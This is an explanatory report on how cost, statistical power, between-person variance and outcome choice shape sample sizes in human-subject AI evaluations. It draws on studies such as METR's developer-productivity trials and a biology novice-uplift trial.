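# Cost, statistical power and recruitment in human-subject AI evaluations

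## What these studies measure and how sample size is worked out

In a human-subject AI evaluation, people carry out a task with an AI system and evaluators score the result. In most AI evaluations, a model answers a fixed set of questions without human participants, and a program or another model grades the answers, so the score describes only the model. Evaluators include people when they want to know how a system affects its users. They usually run an experiment, randomly assigning some participants to use the system and the rest to work without it.

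*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple experiment. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina were given the same office task: read an email from a boss, study several sources about a business problem, and write back with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. One arm (a group or condition that an experiment compares) had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the control arm had no assistant. The session took 21 minutes on average. Among participants with less formal education, those with the assistant scored 1.24 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores spread) higher than those without. Among the more educated, the difference was 0.83 standard deviations.

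Interpreting those scores requires the control arm, because the assistant might be responsible for all of a good reply or none of it. Participants were assigned to the two arms at random, so a difference between the arms' average scores is probably due to the assistant, chance or both. Chance tends to produce smaller differences as more people take part.

### Uplift studies and centaur evaluations

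In AI policy, these experiments are called human uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines them as studies that measure how far access to an AI system changes human performance on a task, using a randomized controlled trial or a similar method. It also calls the label a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. Organizations also use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Safety Institute tied it to the help that bad actors might get from AI, whereas OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant gains from one model version to the next.

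A centaur evaluation scores a person and an AI system working together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed that machine learning researchers use such evaluations much more. They worry that, because benchmarks steer research, testing a model alone rewards developers for replacing people rather than helping them. A score for the pair would also capture qualities such as interpretability and helpfulness, which mean little without a user. They also think centaur evaluations can be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

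*AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, defines the idea more exactly. An evaluation needs a human (who takes part, and with what training), an interface (what the person and the model can see and do) and a scoring rule. Performance Y is then f(K, L), where K is the token or computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Evaluators would report f(0, L) for the person alone, f(K, 0) for the AI alone and f(K, L) for the pair. A human uplift study measures f(K, L) minus f(0, L).

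A centaur evaluation, which tests people working with a model, can do without a no-AI arm. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, also reports scores for 195 participants who worked with a model, using the same automated grading as for models alone. One human entry pools all 195 participants, and the other pools only the 15 with the highest average scores. Luck must have raised the second entry somewhat, because those 15 were selected on the same scores that the entry reports.

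The measured effect of AI assistance depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. A two-arm uplift study, which compares people with and without AI, cannot detect this shortfall because it does not test the AI alone.

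The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives several practical reasons why centaur evaluations remain rare. Human studies are expensive and slow, and their results are harder to reproduce than those of an automated benchmark. Many machine learning teams have little experience designing experiments, and there are no widely trusted simulated users yet on which to test a design first. The lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

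### Standard error, significance and power

The treatment effect is the difference in outcome that AI access causes. A person cannot do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers cannot observe the effect for any individual. Instead, they estimate the average effect from the difference in average outcome between the arms.

The precision of the estimate depends on the standard deviation, the typical distance of individual scores from their average. Suppose graders mark a report out of 100, the standard deviation is 20 points, and an assistant adds 10 points on average. The effect is then half a standard deviation. Researchers like this unit because it lets them compare effects measured on different scales, such as marks out of 100 and completion times in minutes. But if the participants' scores had a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same gain would be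 a full standard deviation, so an effect in these units depends on the participants as well as on the AI.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling chance. It describes how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. For the average of n people, it equals the standard deviation divided by √n. For the difference between two arms of n people each, it equals the standard deviation times √(2/n). With 50 people per arm, the report example has a standard error of 20 × √(2/50), or 4 points.

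An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if an assistant with no effect would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, no more than one time in 20. The estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 8 points. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size, meaning that its estimate is statistically significant.

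Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means accepting a one-in-five risk of missing a real effect. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces the convention to the statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. Cohen offered that weighting only as a reasonable default for behavioral research. It is hard to defend in a study of whether a model helps people build a weapon, where a miss is the dangerous error. Naqvi and colleagues suggest 90% or 95% power where missing a real effect would have severe consequences.

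The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with the chosen power. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty programs, recommends calculating it when a budget or a shortage of eligible people already fixes the sample size. Researchers can then decide whether to go ahead or change the design first.

In a parallel design each participant works in one arm only, as in the Argentine experiment. In a within-subject design each participant works in every arm, so researchers can compare people with themselves. The gain in sensitivity from comparing people with themselves can be large. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a behavior-change tool with a language model in it, had 54 participants, enough to detect a difference of 0.78 standard deviations between conditions but a change of 0.39 within persons. (The 0.39 is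 in units of how much people's changes vary, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

### The formula for two parallel arms

Call the true effect δ, the standard deviation σ and the number of people in each arm n. If researchers could repeat a study many times, the estimates would form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. For 80% power, then, the true effect has to sit 0.84 standard errors above the threshold for significance, which is itself 1.96 standard errors above zero:

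δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × σ × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample size per arm:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

The numbers in brackets are the z-values for 5% significance and 80% power, and σ² is the variance. *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounds the constant from 15.7 to 16 so that statisticians can memorize the formula and use it in meetings without a computer. Lehr acknowledged that the rule is crude for very small studies. When it gives six people per arm, the true power is 72% rather than 80%.

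For an effect of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.25, or 63 people per arm and 126 in all. An exact calculation gives 64 per arm. For an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.04, or 393 per arm and 786 in all. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample, as the rows for 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 show apart from rounding.

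| True effect, in standard deviations | People per arm: 5% significance, 80% power | People per arm: 5% significance, 90% power | People per arm: 0.5% significance, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 85 | 107 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 132 | 167 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 526 | 666 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,102 | 2,663 |

The last column uses the 0.5% significance threshold that Gipiškis and colleagues recommend for novel claims about the effects of AI. They argue that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The stricter threshold increases every required sample size by about 70%.

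The Argentine experiment needed many more people than the 23 per arm that this arithmetic gives for an effect of 0.83, because Cruces and colleagues wanted to know whether AI helps less educated people more. To find out, they had to compare two treatment effects, each with its own sampling error. The two effects differed by about 0.41 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes roughly 190 people in each of four groups (two levels of education, with and without AI), or about 760 in total, assuming scores vary equally in all four.

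### What 110 people can detect

Across 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews with experts, the median sample size was 110 participants. The smallest study had under 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000. All but one were randomized trials that compared access to a language model with a control, and six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts in July and August 2025, starting from published uplift studies of language models and following up referrals, and interviewed the 16 who agreed, for 30 to 70 minutes each. The studies found this way do not cover the whole field, but they include three whose researchers do not expect to publish them, which a literature search would have missed.

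Suppose a study splits 110 people into two arms of 55 and scores each person once. The standard error is √(2/55), or 0.19 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times that, about 0.53. The minimum detectable effect would be about 1.3 with 20 people in total and about 0.08 with 5,000.

The figure of 0.53 happens to match the average benefit that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but 110 is too small a number for studies whose true effect is below that average. Many true effects must lie well below it, because about 93% of the variation between results in their data reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. They also found an asymmetry in the results that can arise when small studies report larger effects than big ones. Some outcomes seem to respond much less to AI. In programming education, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity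 and learning* (2026) puts the average effect on learning at 0.14 standard deviations, from ten studies, with a margin of error that includes zero. If the true effect is 0.14, a trial needs about 800 people per arm to detect it.

A study of 110 people has only about an 18% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. An estimate has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so any significant benefit the study found would be nearly twice the true effect or more. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise planners to treat published effect sizes as upper bounds.

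A null result from such a study is also weak evidence. If the estimated effect were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from −0.37 to +0.37. This matters most in research on misuse, because "no significant uplift" is easy to read as "no uplift". Studying misuse was at least part of the purpose of seven of the 16 studies in the interviews. Estimating an effect to within 0.2 in either direction requires 193 people per arm, three times as many as detecting an effect of 0.5.

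Automated benchmarks also have sampling error, but evaluators can reduce it by adding questions or running the model again, and they can give the same questions to new models. One academic told Paskov and colleagues that when reviewers of an uplift study ask for results on another model, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The researchers would have to recruit a new group of people.

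A trial of a new model against an old one would probably need more people than a trial of a model against no help, because two kinds of help usually differ less than help and no help. In health professions education, according to Naqvi and colleagues, teaching methods typically outperform no intervention by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations but outperform each other by only 0.1 to 0.3. If AI models follow the same pattern and differ by 0.2 standard deviations, it takes 786 people to tell two of them apart.

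Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* for testing human-AI teams, much as Haupt and Brynjolfsson do, but concede that this is far slower and more expensive than running a static benchmark. They propose that developers screen models with standalone benchmarks, use simulated users while trying out designs, and bring in real participants only for systems close to deployment or to establish how well teams perform in a new field. They do not accept simulated users as a substitute at that last stage because they think current ones probably underrepresent the biases, fatigue and emotions of real users.

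## Why differences between participants call for large samples

The sample-size formula for two parallel arms puts all the variation in scores into one number, the standard deviation σ. That variation has several sources, and they respond to different remedies. Some of it averages out when each participant does more tasks, and some averages out only when more people take part. A simple model separates the sources:

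score = average + ability + task difficulty + AI × (average effect + own response) + noise

AI equals 1 when the participant has the system and 0 otherwise. Ability is how far a person's typical unaided score lies above or below the average person's. Task difficulty is how much a task raises or lowers everyone's score. A participant's own response is how far the AI's effect on that person's score lies above or below its average effect, so someone who gains 15 points when the average gain is 10 has a response of +5. Noise is everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep or a lenient grader.

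Between-person variance is the variance of people's long-run average scores. In the no-AI arm it comes from ability alone, and in the AI arm it comes from ability and response to the AI. Within-person variance is the variance of one person's scores across tasks, which comes from task difficulty and noise. If everyone does the same tasks, difficulty affects both arms equally and drops out of the comparison, but the result then applies only to those tasks. The intraclass correlation is the between-person variance divided by the sum of the between-person and within-person variances.

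In the example of the report marked out of 100, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and so a variance of 400. If 120 of that variance is between people and 280 is within people, the intraclass correlation is 120/400, or 0.30.

### Why extra tasks help less and less

Suppose each arm has n people, each person does m tasks, and the variances are the same in both arms. The variance of the difference between the arms is then:

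variance = 2 × (between-person variance + within-person variance / m) / n

Averaging over m tasks divides the within-person part of the variance by m but does not change the between-person part, because each person's ability is the same on every task. The standard error is the square root of the resulting variance.

With 50 people per arm and one report each, the standard error is 4 points, as before. A second report from everyone cuts it to 3.2, ten reports each cut it to 2.4, and a hundred each cut it only to 2.2. More reports from the same 100 people cannot bring it below √(2 × 120 / 50), or 2.19 points. Doubling the number of people, with ten reports each, cuts the standard error to 1.7.

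The table shows how many people each arm needs to detect, with 80% power, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations of a single task score.

| Tasks per person | Intraclass correlation 0.14 | Intraclass correlation 0.30 | Intraclass correlation 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393 | 393 | 393 |
| 2 | 224 | 256 | 295 |
| 5 | 123 | 173 | 236 |
| 10 | 89 | 146 | 216 |
| 20 | 72 | 132 | 207 |
| No limit | 55 | 118 | 197 |

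If differences between participants account for half the variance, giving each person more tasks can at most halve the number of participants needed. If they account for only 14%, giving each person ten tasks instead of one cuts that number by more than three quarters. The best number of tasks per person also depends on how much a task costs relative to recruiting a participant.

### The design effect

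Researchers often express the same arithmetic as a design effect, the factor by which repeated measurement of the same people inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the number of independent scores that would carry as much information. With ten reports per participant and an intraclass correlation of 0.30, the design effect is 3.7. The 500 reports in each arm therefore carry about as much information as 135 reports from different people.

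An analyst who treats all 500 as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the true 2.4. If the assistant has no effect, the analyst would then find a statistically significant one about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

The formula also applies when researchers assign whole groups of people, such as school classes, to arms. Dranias and Whitley (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control of Objective Drift in LLM-Assisted Computer Science Education*, used it to plan a study of AI-assisted programming in which each course section follows one teaching method. They assumed that 10% of the variance lies between sections, so ten students in a single section count as 5.3 independent students. For 20 students, their table gives 11.1, but the formula printed under it gives 6.9, so enlarging a section adds fewer independent students than the table suggests.

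Randomizing tasks instead of people removes differences in ability from the comparison, because each person works both with and without AI, but people still differ in how much AI affects them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) simulated experiments in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each and the effect of AI varied from worker to worker. When the analysis treated the tasks as independent, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in only 88% of experiments, and raising the number of workers to 60 increased this only to 89%. A method that repeats the analysis leaving out one worker at a time, and allows for the small number of workers, reached 95% in both cases.

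The choice of statistical method can decide whether a result counts as significant. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers work through 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a published confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalyzed the data by leaving out one developer at a time and obtained an interval of −0.2% to 42%, which just includes zero.

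Part of the disagreement is about which developers the interval should describe. Becker and colleagues note that clustering by developer is appropriate if one treats the developers as a random sample, which they were not. Without clustering, the interval describes the effect on these 16 people. A reader who wants to know about experienced developers in general needs the wider, clustered interval, and even that assumes the 16 are typical.

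More tasks from the same 16 developers would have added little information about other developers. Lijo estimates that the design could detect a change of about 25% in task time with 80% power. Detecting a 10% change would require about 1,350 tasks and, if the number of developers grew in proportion, about 88 developers.

### Variance components in a human-AI experiment

Few studies of people working with AI publish these variances, but *ComplLLM* (2026) does. Its 232 online participants judged whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations with a chatbot was toxic. They always saw an earlier human label, and for seven conversations they had no other help. For the other 21, they also saw one of three kinds of AI help, each used for seven conversations: a list of features picked out by an AI system, an AI verdict with no explanation, or a short AI explanation of something the earlier label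 might have missed.

The study reports the spread of each component in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. For someone who is right half the time, an increase of 0.10 in log-odds raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and an increase of 0.46 raises it by 11.

| Component | Standard deviation (log-odds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ability without AI | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
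| Response to AI feature list | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Response to bare AI verdict | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.51 |
| Response to AI explanation | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.67 |
| Difficulty of the conversation | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.60 |

People differed little in ability but considerably in how much they benefited from the explanations. This kind of model conventionally sets the variance of the noise in a yes-or-no answer at 3.29. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance between people, is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.23 + 3.29), or about 0.3%, without AI. With the explanations it rises to about 6%, assuming that people's ability is unrelated to how much they benefit. A person's 28 answers would then carry about as much information as 26 independent answers without AI and 11 with the explanations. A pilot study without AI would therefore have badly underestimated how many people the AI arm needed.

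The explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by 57% on average. If their effect varied between participants along a bell curve with the spread in the table, the explanations made about one participant in six less accurate. That share could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%, given the interval for the spread. The AI verdict alone made no clear difference to average accuracy, although it may have helped some people and misled others.

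These components do not carry over to other kinds of work. The participants made quick judgments while looking at the same human label, which probably made their judgments more alike. Completion times can differ more between people. *Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage* (2026), which did not involve AI, timed 23 people on several tasks each and found an intraclass correlation of 0.14 after accounting for task complexity. At that correlation, ten tasks from one person provide about as much information as 4.4 independent ones.

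### Differences in skill with AI

One likely reason participants respond differently is that they vary in skill with AI, which Paskov and colleagues call AI literacy. An expert at an AI company told them that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but the same person might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach different results if one recruits more experienced users.

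Tests of ordinary ability do not fully capture how well someone works with AI. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, gave 667 people reasoning problems to solve with and without AI. Their model could distinguish ability with AI from ability alone. People who were good at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but no better without it. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with moment-to-moment changes in how well a user took the AI's perspective. Screening participants cannot remove that variation, because it occurs within each person.

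Less able users gained most in that experiment, as less educated participants did in the Argentine one. When that happens, scores can vary less between people in the AI arm than in the control arm. In the toxicity experiment they probably varied more. Researchers therefore need to estimate the variance separately in each arm.

The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested four ways to deal with differences in participants' AI skill. Researchers can measure skill and admit only people in a certain range, stratify by skill, train everyone, or adjust for skill in the analysis.

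To stratify, researchers sort participants into skill levels before the experiment and randomize separately within each level, so that both arms get equal numbers from each level. If the analysis also compares participants within the same level, differences between levels no longer add to the standard error. Suppose half the participants are skilled and half are not, and their average scores differ by 0.8 standard deviations. That gap accounts for 0.8² / 4, or 16%, of the variance, so stratifying reduces the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from 393 people per arm to 330. This is a useful reduction for the effort of a short questionnaire, but differences within each level remain.

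Paskov and colleagues also describe uneven AI skill as a possible confounder, something that could distort the comparison between arms. In a randomized study, any imbalance at the start is due to chance, and the standard error already allows for it. Stratifying by AI skill mostly improves precision, which matters most in small studies, where a few expert users in one arm can move the average.

Researchers can train participants to reduce the differences between them. Becker and colleagues gave each developer a 30-minute call about Cursor, an AI code editor that only 44% of them had used before. The researchers considered developers trained once they could use Cursor's AI agent to request, accept and undo changes in their own code. They later sent some developers tips. This training set a minimum standard, but it could not make a beginner as skilled as someone with hundreds of hours of practice.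 Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-assisted tasks made little difference to the slowdown, so unfamiliarity with the basics probably did not cause it.

Training participants also changes what a study measures. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they have learned to use it. A study of trained participants comes closer to measuring the latter, which may matter more for a safety decision, but it will probably overstate what untrained people can do now.

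### Individual responses

Even equally skilled people can treat the same advice differently. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on stocking decisions, considers a case in which weaker participants copy the AI and stronger ones ignore it. The group's average performance can then exceed both the AI's and the average of people working alone, even though no participant beats both the AI and their own unaided work. In the actual experiment, a nontrivial fraction of participants beat both, apparently by using the AI's reasoning to adjust their decisions.

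A parallel design cannot show who benefits from AI, because a person who scores high in the AI arm may be skilled, respond well to AI, or both. Randomizing tasks similarly cannot show which tasks AI helped with. Lijo calculated that the data on the 16 developers are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Researchers can estimate a person's average response to AI by giving that person many tasks with AI and many without. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analyzed data on 140 radiologists, most of whom read 30 cases with AI and 30 different ones without, and defined each radiologist's effect as the reduction in error with AI. Even with 30 cases in each condition, the estimate of each radiologist's effect has a standard error of √(2/30), or 0.26 within-person standard deviations. With seven tasks in each condition,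 it is 0.53. Raw estimates for individuals therefore vary more than the true effects do, and the largest estimate is usually large partly by chance.

METR, which ran the 16-developer experiment, later released data from a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). That is about seven tasks per developer in each condition. If task times vary as much as they did in the first experiment, the raw estimate for a typical individual developer would often be off by about 40%.

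An independent reanalysis of the late-2025 data used a mixed-effects model, which pulls each developer's estimate toward the average, more strongly when there is less data on that person. The reanalysis estimated that AI reduced task time by 7% on average and by 25% for the developer who gained most. It does not give confidence intervals for individual developers, so the 25% figure is a best guess about one person, not an upper limit on what AI can do for anyone.

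The reanalysis also found that AI reduced time by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The one-hour cutoff was chosen from several because it gave a larger contrast, and choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate the difference.

Such differences matter because many developers stayed out of the experiment, or withheld tasks from it, rather than work without AI. In the reanalysis, the average saving rose to about 20% under the assumption that half the relevant developers and tasks were missing and resembled those with the largest gains. This calculation is rough and hypothetical, but it shows how much an average can depend on who takes part when responses vary.

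### Power for subgroups

A study large enough to measure the average effect is usually far too small to show that AI helps one group more than another. Suppose novices and experts each make up half the sample. Each group's effect is estimated from half the people, so the estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate.

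Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two groups' effects takes about 500 people, while detecting an average effect of that size takes 126. Differences between groups are often smaller than the effect itself, and detecting one of 0.25 takes about 2,000. Unequal group sizes also increase the number needed. If only a tenth of participants are experts, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes about 1,400 people, unless researchers recruit a larger share of experts.

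METR reported its late-2025 results separately for ten developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Calculated from the published intervals, the gap between the groups is only about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, the gap would have to be equivalent to cutting one group's task time by about 36% relative to the other's.

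In the first experiment, one subgroup result depended on a single person. Developers seemed to get faster with AI after 50 hours of experience with Cursor, but only one developer had that much. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. Adding that developer's tasks would have changed the group's estimated speedup from 25% to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues had said that they lacked the data to draw strong conclusions about experience.

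They also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, many by splitting the data, and warned readers not to rely heavily on any one. If an analyst tested 21 independent factors at the 5% level and none of them mattered, there would still be a 66% chance of at least one significant result. Researchers who care about a particular subgroup should name it in advance and calculate the sample size for that comparison, as Cruces and colleagues needed to do for education.

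### A uniform or a varied sample

Recruiting similar people is the simplest way to reduce between-person variance. In the report example, halving the standard deviation to 10 points cuts the required sample from 63 people per arm to 16. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed preferred curated samples for this reason, or because fewer people dropped out. They accepted that these samples were smaller or less representative.

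A uniform sample gives a precise estimate only for people like its participants. The developers in the first METR experiment had worked on their projects for five years on average, and Becker and colleagues caution that AI might save substantial time in unfamiliar code or on small new projects. Recruiting more developers with similar experience on their projects would narrow the confidence interval but would not show whether AI saves time in those other settings.

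Results vary widely between settings. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* combined 16 estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity. The average benefit was 0.33 standard deviations, but true effects differed between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.6 and +1.25. Differences in tools and tasks must account for some of that range, so recruiting a wider mix of people would not remove all of it.

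A varied sample costs more because σ is larger, and its average gain depends on the mix of skill levels. If novices gain 15 points and experts 5, a sample with equal numbers of each shows an average gain of 10. In a population that is 90% novices, the average gain would be 14. Researchers can recalculate the average for the population they care about if they recorded each person's skill and recruited enough people at every level. An evaluator who can afford only 100 people often cannot recruit enough at every level, and may do better to study only the group the decision concerns.

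## How the choice of outcome changes statistical power

Researchers who cannot afford more participants can sometimes learn more from each one by changing what they record. Besides whether a participant succeeded, they can record how long success took, how many steps the participant completed, or how much of an answer was right. The choice of outcome can change the required sample size several-fold.

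### Pass/fail scores

In the example of the report marked out of 100, detecting a 10-point gain takes 63 people per arm if the analysis uses the marks. If graders record only whether each report reaches a pass mark of 50, a report with 49 marks counts the same as one with 10. A participant whose mark rises from 20 to 45 because of AI then adds no evidence that AI helps.

The loss of statistical power depends on where the pass mark lies. The table assumes that marks follow a bell curve and that AI adds the same 10 points throughout.

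| Pass rate without AI | Pass rate with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 20% | 37% | 112 |
| 10% | 22% | 149 |
| 5% | 13% | 214 |
| 1% | 3% | 586 |

The first row is close to the best case, where the pass mark is halfway between the two arms' averages. Even in that case, a pass/fail analysis needs about 60% more people than an analysis of the scores themselves, according to *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, a paper on medical trials. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) gives a similar figure for splitting a bell-shaped measure at its median, which requires 1.57 times the sample.

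The lower rows approach a floor effect, where the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI, so the results don't show any help AI gave. Very easy tasks have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. If 90% of people pass without AI, the same 10 points raise the pass rate only to 96%, and detecting the change takes about 250 people per arm.

### Rare successes

If the success rates in the two arms are p₁ and p₂, the sample size per arm for 5% significance and 80% power is:

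n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05², or about 430 people per arm. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% requires only 79 per arm, while detecting one from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300.

A low starting success rate is not a problem if AI adds many percentage points. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes 138 people per arm, compared with 389 for a rise from 45% to 55%, because pass/fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50%. But if AI multiplies the success rate by a modest factor, the difference to detect is very small when the starting rate is low.

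When the success rates in both arms are low, the precision of their ratio depends mainly on the number of successes. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of successes in each arm. With ten successes in each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 times the estimate, whether each arm has 200 people or 10,000.

### The Active Site trial

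The largest published laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices had this problem. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in which they worked on five biology tasks without instruction. Three of these were core tasks, which stood in for skills needed to make a virus.

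All participants received four hours of training in using language models before randomization. The 77 people in the AI arm could then use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the control arm could use only the internet. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which arm a sample came from. The primary outcome, on which the main conclusion would rest, was completion of all three core tasks.

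The researchers expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete them, based on simulations from a pilot. They planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, at the 5% level, and needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropout. They enrolled 153 in a single batch, so they could not save money by stopping recruitment early.

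Sixty-four people in each arm attended at least 35 sessions. The main analysis also includes the other 25, most of whom count as failures. In the table, P is the probability of a result at least as favorable to AI as the one observed if AI had no effect.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
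| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, cell culture success was 80% with AI and 63% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because people may leave a study for reasons related to their arm, although equal numbers stayed in each arm here.

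Five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm completed the core tasks. With about 76 people per arm and a control rate of 6.6%, the trial would have had 80% power only if AI raised completion to roughly 22%. With five completions in the control arm, the AI arm needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Detecting a doubling of the success rate, rather than the odds, would take about 320 people per arm.

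The plan failed because the core tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had assumed control success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production. The actual rate was close to the assumed one for cell culture, but it was only 18% for molecular cloning and 12% for virus production.

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Their median forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it. If those forecasts had been right, the trial would have needed about 116 people per arm for its planned 90% power. The virologists surveyed did worst, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

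Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of a low success rate. If the true rate is 6.6%, there is about a one-in-four chance that nobody in a pilot of 20 people succeeds, and about a one-in-seven chance that 15% or more do.

Requiring success on all three core tasks also made success rarer. Active Site says the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. The chances multiply this way only if the tasks are independent, in which case about 1.2% of the control arm would have succeeded. The actual figure was 6.6%, probably because the same able people tended to succeed on several tasks.

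### What the null result rules out

The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with no effect, with AI cutting completion by three quarters, and with AI more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with 36% power would have missed the effect about two times in three.

But the trial provides evidence against very large effects. The interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, and its upper end is far below the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for.

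Whether this is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be worrying. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that misuse studies have 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and gives a fivefold improvement as an example. At the observed control rate, a fivefold improvement would mean that 33% of the AI arm completed the core tasks, and the trial had about 99% power to detect that. A policymaker who would worry about a doubling needs a much larger trial to detect it.

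Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial with a fivefold effect, in which 5% of participants succeeded without AI and 25% with it. In this scenario, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

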